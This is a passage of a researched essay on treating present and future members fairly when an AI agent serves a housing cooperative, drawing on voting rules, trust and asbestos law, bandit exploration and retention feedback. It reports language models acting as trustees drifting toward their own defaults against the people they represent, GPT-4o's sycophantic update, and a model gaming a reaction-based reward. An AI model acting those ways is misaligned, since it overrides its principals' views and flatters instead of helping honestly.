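*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies members who belong to the group but miss some votes. If absent voters are recorded as approving nothing, the voting rule Perpetual Consensus adds to their weight each time, and they return with too much influence. The paper instead gives each voter an "artificial delegate", a small program that learns from their past approvals how much they care about features such as cost, and votes on their behalf when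 they are away.

They ran 100 simulations of 50 votes each, with a majority of 14 voters, a minority of 6 and five options per vote. Absences made Perpetual Consensus and a related rule, Perpetual Quota, clearly less fair. With delegates, fairness stayed roughly stable until voters missed more than half of the votes. As absence approached 100 per cent, the delegates had too little to learn from and fairness declined. A household that has not joined yet has missed every vote, so a delegate would have nothing to learn from.

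### Keeping the record by option or by type

A group can avoid having to give newcomers a voting record by keeping records for the options instead of the people. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (2019) describes a method by the German logician in which candidates carry their votes forward from one election to the next, and each winner loses some votes. In a modified version, the winner loses as many votes as there are voters. Among the eight friends, pizza would gain five points a week and curry three, and the winner would lose eight. When the four newcomers arrive, curry starts to gain seven points a week, and the winner's loss rises to twelve. But the method requires the same options to come up every time, so a cooperative that votes on paint in May and bicycle racks in June has no scores to carry over.

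Another approach comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Cities usually repeat the process every year, and residents come and go in between. *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting* (Lackner et al.) therefore tracks types of voter, such as the residents of a district, rather than individuals. It considers three aims: equal welfare for all types, the smallest possible inequality between types, and equal welfare in the long run.

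These aims are harder to meet when the group must fund a project fully or not at all, the setting covered in Rey and Maly's survey, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023). Suppose the cooperative has a yearly budget of 60,000, families want a playground for 60,000, and older residents want handrails and a ramp for 45,000. The budget covers only one of these projects a year, so the cooperative cannot treat families and older residents equally in any one year. Even if it funds one project this year and the other next year, the families are 15,000 ahead, and nothing ensures that a later proposal will make up exactly that difference.

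Types outlast their members, so a family that moves in next year inherits the record of earlier families. That seems right for a playground, which the new family can use, but less fair for last year's summer party, which it missed. Someone also has to decide which types exist, and it is easy to leave out a type with no members today, such as wheelchair users in a building with no ramp.

### Guardians, legal representatives and a commissioner

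None of these methods lets people who have not joined influence a decision before it is made. Courts have long dealt with this problem by appointing someone to represent them. In the Hemsley case, a guardian argued on behalf of five great-grandchildren who were too young to speak for themselves. Courts also appoint representatives for beneficiaries who are not yet born.

In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 allows courts to approve changes to a trust on behalf of unborn people, generally only if the change benefits them. Adult beneficiaries have to consent for themselves. The American Uniform Trust Code, a model law, lets a living beneficiary represent an unborn one if their interests are substantially identical and do not conflict. If nobody suitable exists, a court can appoint a representative. That representative may consider benefits to living family members, and so may agree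 to give up some of an unborn child's capital because the child's parents would gain. This weakens the protection when the interests of the generations conflict.

A guardian in a trust case can usually work out easily what an unborn beneficiary would want, since nearly everyone prefers more capital to less. A spokesman for the cooperative's future households could be similarly confident that they will want a sound roof, but could only guess whether they will prefer a playground or a car park.

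American asbestos cases tested whether the same lawyers could represent both present and future claimants. In 1993, twenty companies that had made or sold asbestos products reached a settlement with lawyers representing everyone who had been exposed to those products but had not yet sued. Some of these people were already ill, but many more were healthy and might fall ill decades later. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to let the settlement go ahead as a class action, a single case that binds a whole group.

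The court thought the members' situations differed too much for a single class. It also found that the same representatives could not fairly serve both groups, because people who are ill want generous payments now, while healthy people want a fund that will keep its value until they need it. The settlement did not adjust payments for inflation, which hurt only those who would claim late. The judges also doubted whether people with no symptoms could understand a notice about whether to stay in the class.

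*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a settlement of about $1.5 billion that gave class members no right to leave. Its supporters argued that this was justified because the money was limited. The court replied that the parties had negotiated the limit themselves without proving that no more was available, and that the company would have kept nearly all its net worth. The court also required separate lawyers for present and future claimants. The lawyers who negotiated the deal had many current clients, whose own settlements depended partly on its success.

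Bankruptcy law provides the separate representation that these settlements lacked. Since 1994, a court barring future asbestos claims against a bankrupt company has had to appoint a legal representative for the people who will bring them. The idea came from the Manville bankruptcy in the 1980s, when the court appointed such a representative. At least 75 per cent of the present claimants who vote must approve the company's plan. Future claimants have no vote, but their representative can negotiate, object and appeal, and still has a say in the payment percentage once the trust is running.

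The representative's independence is a weak point, because the bankrupt company often proposes the candidate. In a 2022 decision about the talc supplier Imerys, a federal appeals court held that a representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to future claimants and be able to argue effectively for them.

If the cooperative's agent takes instructions from present households, it has the same conflict as the *Amchem* lawyers, and telling it to consider future households too doesn't remove that conflict. A separate spokesman for future households, with their own instructions and pay that the board cannot cut, comes closer to what the court asked for.

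In Wales, a public official speaks for future generations. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. The commissioner cannot veto a decision, but a body must follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for doing something else. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than a billion pounds, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The government cited the road's cost and environmental harm, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered.

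An office that represents future generations depends on the legislature that created it. Israel's parliament set up such a commission in 2001 and did not appoint a new commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006.

### Two experiments on deciding for later groups

Laboratory games give some idea of when people will protect those who come after them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had groups of five draw on a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Players earned only what they took, so they gained nothing from holding back.

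When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, usually within a few groups, even though about two-thirds of them took a sustainable 10 or less. A minority was enough to destroy it, because if four people take 10 and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 instead of 50. If each player has a two-thirds chance of taking 10 or less, all five will do so only about 13 per cent of the time.

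In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median vote. Three restrained players could then outvote two greedy ones, and groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting also reassured people who were willing to take less only if others did. It failed when it bound only three of the five players. If the two unbound players take 20 each, the other three must share 10 to preserve the pool.

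This result suggests that a binding vote of the cooperative's present households can protect later ones without anyone speaking for them. But the vote worked because most players already wanted to leave enough, and it could not have helped if three of the five had been greedy. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas households can honestly disagree about how long a roof will last, and those about to move have a reason to believe the optimistic estimate.

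Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the use of a spokesman. Groups of three people discussed which of two options to take and how to divide the money. The first group could take 36 dollars or 27. If it took 36, both amounts fell by 9 dollars for the next group, to 27 and 18. If it took 27, the next group had the same choice as the first.

Only 28 per cent of ordinary groups took the smaller amount. In other groups, the experimenters asked one of the three members to speak for later generations, and 60 per cent of these groups took the smaller amount. The spokesman received no extra money and no veto, so the effect came from allowing, or perhaps obliging, somebody to raise the subject. Each person gave up about 3 dollars on average. A household asked to pay thousands towards a roof that will outlast its stay may be harder to persuade, and a real board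 would hear the same spokesman's arguments year after year.

### Whether a language model could speak for absent members

A language model could speak for future households at every meeting for little money. It could read the building's surveys, set out how each option would affect a household arriving in ten years, and keep doing so long after a volunteer had lost interest. Its arguments would depend on how its designer understood the role.

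Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for those people. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each). They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied backgrounds, then had the models vote on these people's behalf. The models voted on one set of policies that experts broadly agree about, including vaccination and water fluoridation, and on a second, contested set that included the minimum wage and immigration.

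As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The vote went to the option with the higher U. When α is near 1, distant periods count almost as much as the first. In another version, the model gave just one short-term score and one long-term score. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a biography, and called the answer its default.

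On contested policies, the models moved towards their own defaults when they gave most weight to the long term:

| Votes matching the model's default | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican biographies | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic biographies | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
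| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The last four rows are averages across the models. The defaults leaned liberal, so people with conservative views had their trustee vote against them far more often. On immigration, support for an increase rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. But every model's default answers already matched the experts on these policies, so the results cannot show whether the models reasoned well about people's long-term interests or simply went back to their default answers.

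The biographies were invented, so nobody could check whether a vote served the person's interests. Companies have since released much more capable models, but more capability may not solve the problem, because the larger model in each tested pair drifted further towards its default on contested policies.

The result matters more for future members than for the people in the study. A model can act as a delegate only for someone whose views it can predict, and it has no personal details from which to predict the views of a household that will arrive in ten years. It has to represent that household as a trustee with a long horizon, the setting in which the models relied most on their own views. If the model reports that future households want fewer parking spaces, none of them can yet disagree.

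A designer can reduce the danger by giving the model less to decide. The model could describe several kinds of household that might move in and how each option would affect them, leaving the vote to people. The board could also ask the model for its own opinion first, as Fulay and colleagues did, and be suspicious if all the imagined households share it. Using the same model to manage the fund and to speak for later members would be a poor substitute for the separate representation that *Amchem* required, because both copies would have the same defaults.

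### Who can authorise a spokesman

The democratic objection to all these spokesmen is that nobody they speak for has chosen them. Voters authorise an ordinary representative and can remove one who serves them badly, but future members can do neither. On this view, a spokesman for the future is just another present person or program whose opinions get extra weight, and an agent should answer only to present members because only they can authorise it. Bachmann and colleagues likewise make authorisation the first collective decision about any AI system, meaning that the people it affects should decide whether to use it at all. They accept that regulators or advocacy groups may stand in for a public without the technical knowledge to take part, but members of that public, unlike future members, can complain about their stand-ins.

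The reply is that people can only authorise others to do what they have a right to do themselves. Present households may spend their own money as they like, but the repair fund is not only theirs. A widow cannot authorise the trustees to give her the children's capital, however clearly she asks. A guardian can also object on a child's behalf without having been appointed by the child.

This reply justifies a spokesman who defends a definite claim, such as a sound roof or a repair fund that keeps pace with the building's needs. It gives much weaker support to one who votes on the colour of the stairwell, where later households have no identifiable claim and the spokesman would have to invent their preferences. Reasonable powers for the spokesman would therefore resemble the Welsh commissioner's: to see the accounts, make recommendations and demand written reasons when the board rejects them.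 The spokesman might also be able to take the board to an outside arbitrator if it spends money that the rules reserve for later.

Households that join in year eight can read what the spokesman argued in year one and replace a person or model that argued badly for them, but they cannot recover money the board has already spent. Present members still have to make the first appointment. If they can also dismiss the spokesman for objecting, the spokesman becomes another adviser to them instead of a representative of future members.

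## When early members pay for learning and dissatisfied members leave

The agent serves later households using what it learned while serving earlier ones. It explores by trying options whose value it does not know, and exploits by picking whatever looks best on the evidence so far. Too much exploration gives present members poor results from failed experiments, while too little can leave later members with a mediocre option because the agent never tried a better one.

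Each current user would prefer the option that looks best so far, so an agent that tries anything else does so only to benefit later users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

### Whether a trial is worth its cost

Suppose the cooperative's agent books plumbers, and its usual firm fixes half of all faults on the first visit. A new firm has a 30 per cent chance of being better, with a success rate of 0.7, and a 70 per cent chance of being worse, with a rate of 0.3. Its expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If the agent sends the new firm to 50 members, they can expect 21 first-visit repairs, 4 fewer than the 25 they could expect from the usual firm.

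After 50 visits the agent will almost certainly know which kind of firm it has. There is a 30 per cent chance that each later repair will then go better by 0.2, so the trial is worth an expected 0.06 to each later member who needs one repair. If the agent will serve 1,000 people in all, the other 950 gain a total of 57. If it will serve only 100, the other 50 gain a total of 3, which is less than the loss from the trial. The trial breaks even at about 117 people, so whether it is justified depends on how many people the agent is expected to serve.

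The forecast also affects how large the trial should be. If the agent tries the firm on only 11 members and adopts it when more than half of the visits succeed, it will misjudge the firm about 8 per cent of the time.

| Members in the trial | Expected cost to them | Gain to the rest if 100 people in all | Gain to the rest if 1,000 people in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 43.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 57 |

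The small trial is worthwhile even for 100 people, while the large one is better for 1,000. An agent will experiment too much on current members if its estimate of future membership is too high, and learn too little for later members if the estimate is too low.

Trial members can also benefit if they stay. Someone who needs two more repairs gains 0.12 from knowing which firm to call, more than the 0.08 she lost in the trial.

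### When varied members make trials unnecessary

A greedy algorithm, which always picks what looks best, would never call the new firm, because 0.42 is less than 0.5. But Raghavan and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm can learn nearly as well as any other if its users differ enough.

In the model, every option has a list of features for each user, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are the same for everyone, but the agent doesn't know them. The features also vary slightly at random from one user to the next. A greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in large enough batches almost matches the lowest possible regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With some further assumptions, regret grows no faster than roughly the cube root of the number of users, so this upper limit only about doubles when there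 are eight times as many users.

Variety among members helps the agent learn because different options look best for different people. The new plumbing firm might look better for flats with old lead pipes and worse elsewhere. The agent would send the firm to those flats for their members' own benefit, and the results would help it predict how the firm would do in the rest of the building. If all the flats were alike, the firm would look worse everywhere, so the agent would never send it and would learn nothing about it. The guarantees also weaken as the variation between users shrinks.

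Without enough variety, a large group's data can even make exploration more harmful to a small one. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, an agent directs drivers across one of two bridges. Ninety-five per cent of drivers can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, and a few can use either. A standard algorithm that favours less familiar options already has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends those few across the bottom one, even if it is slower. If the algorithm had served only the minority, it would have had more data on the bottom bridge and tried the top one.

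*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) calls this example "somewhat pathological" because the harm disappears if the number of drivers grows without limit while the difference between the bridges stays the same. That is less reassuring for a group that may last only twenty years. A large early cohort leaves records only of the options it used, so a later minority may have to try the others.

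### Free riding and Nash bargaining

People who learn from others' experiments can avoid much of the loss that comes from trying worse options themselves. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares someone who has to explore alone with someone who can watch another person explore. The lone learner's regret grows with the logarithm of time, so it roughly doubles between round 100 and round 10,000, while the free rider's total regret can stay below a fixed limit forever. In some cases the free rider needs to see only which options the other person chooses, not the results.

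Baek and Farias ask how groups should divide the losses from exploration. Suppose groups A and B each need ten trials of a poor option to find out that it is poor. A loses 1 per trial and B loses 2, so they lose 10 and 20 if they learn separately. If they share results, ten trials are enough for both, and the total loss is smallest when A runs them all. A then loses 10, the same as it would have lost alone, and B loses nothing. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, any policy that minimises total regret leaves at least one group with no gain from sharing.

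They propose a method that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining. A group's gain is how much less it loses than it would have lost by learning alone, and the method chooses the plan with the largest product of gains. If B runs b of the ten trials, A gains b and B gains 20 − 2b. The product b(20 − 2b) is highest when b is 5. A then loses 5 and B loses 10, so each loses half of what it would have lost alone, although the total loss rises from 10 to 15.

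Baek and Farias applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They then calculated how much three racial groups would lose in the long run while an algorithm learned whether to give each patient a low, medium or high dose.

| Loss from learning | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
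|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C gains only 7.6 from sharing data, while B gains 69.2. Nash bargaining more than triples C's gain and raises the total loss by only 1 per cent. The burden is still unequal, since C loses 54 and A loses nothing. When Baek and Farias grouped the patients by age instead, Nash bargaining reduced the total gain from sharing by about 6 per cent. In simulations with a deliberately lopsided set of options, the reduction was much larger, typically between a third and a half of the gain.

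### From simultaneous groups to successive cohorts

In Baek and Farias's model, members of every group keep arriving at random, so the groups can take turns running trials. Successive cohorts can't do this, because a cohort that has left gains nothing from later trials. Unless later members compensate it, the first cohort can't do better than it would alone, so the product of the cohorts' gains cannot rise above zero.

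The method can still give an answer if later members can pay early ones to run the trial. Suppose 50 members could try the new plumbers and another 950 will join later. If the first 50 run the trial, the later members gain 57. If they refuse, 50 of the later members could run it at a cost of 4, and the remaining 900 would gain 54, for a net gain of 50. The early trial is therefore worth 7 to later members and costs the first cohort 4. Nash bargaining sets the payment halfway between these amounts, at 5.5, or 0.11 for each person in the trial.

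If the firm is taking new customers only this year, later members cannot run their own trial, so the early trial is worth the full 57 to them. The same method then gives a payment of 30.5. The division depends heavily on what later members could have done for themselves, and they are not present to dispute it.

Every cohort also has a reason to delay the trial. Each time 50 members leave it to the next cohort, the group as a whole loses 3 in expectation, because those members use the old firm without learning anything.

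In a cooperative that runs many small trials, each cohort could benefit from earlier trials and, in return, take on some new ones for the next cohort. The agent would record these new trials in its fairness memory as burdens. The first cohort would still need a payment, because it inherits no results.

### Consent and compensation

Doctors have long faced the question of when they may put some patients at risk to treat later ones better. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, holds that the search for knowledge must never override the rights and interests of research participants. Participants must consent after learning about the risks, and they may withdraw at any time. Under such a rule, a gain of 57 for later members doesn't justify imposing a loss of 4 on people who haven't agreed to it.

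Many ethicists also require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Trying the new plumbers would probably not meet this requirement, because the agent thinks they are more likely to be worse. That matters less when fixing a dripping tap than when testing a drug. A member might reasonably accept worse odds for a small payment, provided the agent tells her what they are.

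The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979, warns against placing the burden of research on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results. Its concern is with groups, so patients with a fatal illness may volunteer for research that will help only later patients with the same disease. The warning likewise need not rule out testing a sealant on households that are about to move, since they belong to the group that the trial will help. But because a departing household won't be there to benefit, its consent matters more than that of a household that expects to stay and use the results.

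Individual consent is hard to apply to something people share. If ten households use a stairwell, one household's refusal would block the trial for the other nine. The agent could look for a stairwell where everybody agrees. If there isn't one, the board could approve a low-risk trial and promise to reverse it if damp appears.

The agent could pay the 50 people in the plumbing trial before or after the results. Paying each person 0.08 in advance costs 4. Paying each person 0.2 only if the firm turns out to be worse costs 7 in expectation, because nobody gives anything back if the firm turns out to be better. Later payments match the actual harm more closely, but the agent has to find people who have moved away. Either scheme is affordable if 1,000 people will use the results, but neither is if only 100 will. The money can reasonably come from the repair fund, since later households will share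 both the fund and the knowledge.

The payer also needs good information to keep its total payments down. In *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017) study payments to short-sighted decision makers, such as lenders who would otherwise pick whichever borrower looks best today. The payments are meant to ensure that borrowers are treated fairly, but they also encourage exploration. If the payer sees everything the lenders see, its total payments can grow with roughly the square root of the number of decisions. If it sees only their choices and there are three or more options, guaranteeing fairness in every round makes the total grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

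Kannan and colleagues also mention research in which the organiser doesn't pay people but controls what they learn about earlier results. An agent that did this could get members to explore without paying them, but their consent would no longer be informed.

### How departures change what the agent learns

A member who gets poor service may simply leave. If the agent learns from its users, it then has less data about people like her, and its next version may suit them even less. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave an early mathematical account of this feedback:

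λₖ′ = λₖν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the number of users from group k in this round and λₖ′ is the number in the next. Rₖ is the group's average loss, such as its error rate, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number who join. If the fraction who leave equals the error rate, a group with a constant error rate levels off at bₖ/Rₖ users. With 1,000 newcomers each round, the group levels off at 10,000 users if the error rate is 10 per cent and at 5,000 if it is 20 per cent.

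When dissatisfied members leave, their group has less influence on the next version, because most training minimises the average loss over present users. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance differences gave one group slightly more data, the model shifted towards that group, and after 500 rounds the other group had nearly disappeared from the data.

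Another of their examples shows how a small lead grows. One group wants a setting of −1 and the other wants +1. The system uses the average of its users' preferred settings, each user's loss is the squared distance from their own preference, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. With equal groups, the setting is 0 and every user's loss is 1. If the +1 group gets slightly ahead, the setting moves towards +1, more of that group's members stay, and its lead grows by about 10 per cent each round. Eventually the setting is close to +1 and only about 2 per cent of the other group's users stay for a second round, so nearly all of that group's users are newcomers about to leave.

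As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues train the model on a worst-case mix of its data, giving extra weight to users for whom the model's loss is large. The method doesn't require group labels, but it does require an assumption about how small the smallest group may be. They tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers retyped tweets and reported whether they would keep using the system. In a simulation built from the workers' answers, retention for the minority dialect rose from 0.7 to 0.85, and retention for the majority fell slightly.

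The method has trouble telling a neglected group from noisy or malicious data, because both produce large losses. It also cannot help a group that no longer appears in the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that other fairness rules can speed up a group's decline unless they equalise whatever makes people leave.

### Recommenders

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) find that better training alone does not solve the problem. They assume that groups receiving more accurate predictions grow at the expense of the others. They prove that if the operator always deploys the most accurate model for its current users, only a population with a single group is stable.

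Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time for group A and 60 per cent for group B, and another model does the reverse. With equal groups, either model is right 75 per cent of the time overall. If A grows to 60 per cent of users, the first model scores 78 per cent and the second 72, so the operator deploys the first, and A's share grows further as dissatisfied members of B leave. Once B has gone, overall accuracy is 90 per cent, so an operator who watched only this figure would see steady progress even though neither model had improved.

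Real training uses limited data and imperfect methods, which can sometimes keep groups together. In one of Saig and Rosenfeld's tests, a model trained on an equal mix of ordinary and mirror-image photographs was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.6 per cent for a model trained on one kind. But the mix was still unstable in their simulation until they reweighted the training data. If the target is an equal split and the groups have drifted to 60 and 40 per cent, their rule trains the model as if the shares were 40 and 60. Somebody therefore has to decide what mix of users the service should have. The theory describes where a population ends up in the long run but not how quickly it gets there, and it assumes that nothing else affects who stays.

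Newcomers can strengthen the effect if they resemble present users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. Each round, users in the first group have a 40 per cent chance of getting a recommendation, and users in the second have a 50 per cent chance. Those who get none leave, and newcomers with the same mix of groups as the current users replace them. On average, the second group's share rises from 50.5 per cent to about 74 per cent after ten rounds and 89 per cent after twenty, even though the system never retrains. In a service that also retrained on its users, the retraining would add to this effect.

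Refusing applicants also leaves gaps in the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that receive outcome data only for the people they accept, and shows that retraining on this data can lead to errors. An agent that controls admission may therefore never learn that it misjudged the applicants it turned away.

### Language models trained on present users' feedback

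Companies also train language models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, called a "Love" reaction. Meta then used those predictions as a reward when training a language model, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on this reward got 28 per cent more Love reactions, but its tone became bubblier and it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Training too hard for reactions also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

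Only about 0.1 per cent of messages got a Love reaction, and these were concentrated in a few uses, including emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. People who use the assistant for other things therefore had less influence on this reward. Han and colleagues chose the signal partly because it predicts retention. New users had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week for every 10 percentage points more of their first-day feedback that was Love reactions. The test measured reactions among people using the service, and did not track who left or how the next version treated people like them.

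OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company's early view, given in *expanding on sycophancy*, was that several changes combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI withdrew the update and admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The conflict was partly between users' immediate reactions and their own later interests.

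Among the people who stay, those who rate replies are also an unusual sample. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) report a deployed language model with only 34 per cent positive ratings, although its estimated true quality was 83 per cent. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. They correct for this by estimating quality separately for each topic and weighting the topics by how often they come up. In tests with simulated ratings, their best method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. That method needed outside knowledge of how often people leave each kind of rating.

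The correction still weights topics by how often they come up in current conversations. If people who wanted help with tax forms have given up on the service, tax forms come up less often and get less weight. Dissatisfied people can therefore be under-represented among the remaining users, even if they are over-represented among those who submit ratings.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well data from an app's existing users can predict the behaviour of potential new users when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The operator's data would then make the predictions look accurate even though they were wrong for the wider population.

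These studies show that feedback from present users can shift a language model's behaviour towards what those users reward, and that their ratings can misrepresent what even they want. The studies don't track departures across successive versions of a deployed language model, so the evidence that departures drive the full feedback loop still comes mainly from theory and simulation. The effect is probably slower in a housing cooperative, where moving out is expensive. But a household can stop reporting faults long before it moves, and an agent that learns from repair requests could wrongly infer that the household is satisfied.

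An operator can keep the data it gathered from people who leave and ask some of them why. To find out what would have kept them, it has to try something different with similar newcomers, who then risk worse service during the experiment.

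## How to check whether the agent has kept the balance

Beneficiaries of a trust who think the trustee has favoured someone else can ask a court to review the decision. Under the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act, however, the court presumes that the trustee's division between income and capital is fair and reasonable to everyone. It can overrule the trustee only for an abuse of discretion, which roughly means that the trustee acted in bad faith, for an improper purpose or as no reasonable trustee would. A judge who would have chosen a 4 per cent payout therefore generally has to let a payout of 3 or 5 per cent stand. California's version, reprinted by FindLaw, applies the same standard when a trustee decides not to use a power.

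If the court finds an abuse, it tries to put the beneficiaries where they would have been without it. It may order the trustee to move money between income and capital, or to pay someone who received too little. It may also make an overpaid beneficiary return money, or have the trustee withhold part of that person's later payments. Withholding works only while there are payments left to make. If a life tenant has received 100,000 too much and the trustee recovers 10,000 a year, the successors are still 60,000 short if she dies after four years. In the housing cooperative, the households that gained may move out before anyone notices.

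Trustees can also go to court before they act. If a trustee's petition explains the proposed decision, the facts behind it and its effect on a beneficiary, that beneficiary can block the decision only by showing that it would be an abuse.

A trustee who adjusts between income and capital has to describe the adjustment in the yearly report to beneficiaries, because they can't challenge a decision they don't know about. But under the Uniform Trust Code, yearly reports go automatically only to beneficiaries who can currently receive payments, and others have to ask for them. A household that will join the cooperative in ten years can't ask, so the cooperative's agent would also need to send its reports to a spokesman for future households and keep them for newcomers to read.

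### The Nestle fund

Even a beneficiary with good evidence of mismanagement can fail to prove that it cost her anything. The best-known English example is the Court of Appeal's *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992). William Nestle died in 1922 and left about £50,000 in trust after debts and taxes. His widow received a fixed yearly sum, his two sons received income for life, and his granddaughter inherited the capital of £269,203 when the last of them, her father, died in 1986. Prices had risen twentyfold, so the fund would have needed to reach £1 million to keep its value.

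The bank had managed the trust badly. The will let it buy shares in any British company, but for decades the bank believed it could buy only the kinds William had owned, and it never asked a lawyer. Until 1960 all the shares in the widow's fund were in banks and insurers. One judge found that between 1922 and 1959 the bank had changed only one investment of its own accord, although it had started with 53.

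The granddaughter lost because she could not show that a competent trustee would have left her more. From 1922 to 1960 the bank and insurance shares grew 4.2-fold, while an index of leading shares grew 6.6-fold. The court did not treat the difference as her loss, because 21 of 33 professionally managed growth funds in a later period had also done worse than the index, and it could not assume that all 21 were managed incompetently.

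The later investments were harder still to judge. Both sons had moved abroad and pressed the bank to buy government bonds that paid them tax-free income. The bonds also escaped death duties, which helped later beneficiaries, although buying them looks like favouring the current ones. Her father's bonds were worth £123,700 when he died, and leaving her the same amount would have taken about £260,000 of taxable investments.

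The judges also refused to assess the bank's choices with hindsight. Shares had seemed risky in the 1920s and 1930s, and even her own expert accepted the bank's mix of shares and bonds up to the late 1940s. A bad reason for a decision was also not enough to make the bank liable. In 1959 it rejected its brokers' advice to buy shares with about £5,000 from the sale of the family house, apparently because it doubted that the will allowed it to buy them. Two of the judges thought the decision defensible anyway, because more than three-quarters of the fund was already in shares.

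At the trial in 1988, Mr Justice Hoffmann refused to adopt a rule that trustees must preserve the fund's real value, though such a rule would have made her case simple. He thought it would be "an inhuman law" that held trustees to a mechanical rule when a widow had fallen on hard times and the heir was young and well off. He also pointed out that trustees have to act on predictions, so they cannot treat the two sides' interests as known quantities. Without a fixed rule, trustees are free to help a poor widow, but it is harder to prove that they helped her too much.

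Hoffmann also held, in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank*, that the granddaughter had no right to accounts of the income after 1938, because she could not receive any of it. Without those accounts, she lacked part of the information needed to compare what the two generations had received.

An AI agent could leave much better evidence than the bank did. It could record each major decision along with the options it rejected, its forecasts and its understanding of its powers. If it had misread those powers, an auditor could correct the mistake and rerun a saved copy of the agent on the information it had at the time. The rerun would show what the agent would have decided, although the auditor would still have to estimate how some of those decisions would have turned out. The board could also choose a benchmark in advance, such as a standard mix of shares and bonds, so that neither side could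 pick a convenient one afterwards.

### Adding up what each cohort pays and receives

A cohort account compares what members who joined in the same period contribute with what they receive. It doesn't require proof that anyone did wrong, and it can reveal a shift too gradual to notice in any single decision.

The economists Alan Auerbach, Jagadeesh Gokhale and Laurence Kotlikoff introduced the method for public finances in 1991 as generational accounting. For each birth cohort, they calculated the present value of the taxes its members would pay over the rest of their lives, minus the benefits they would receive. People born later have to pay for any government spending that people alive today do not cover.

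The same reasoning works for a fund:

A = N₁ + N₂

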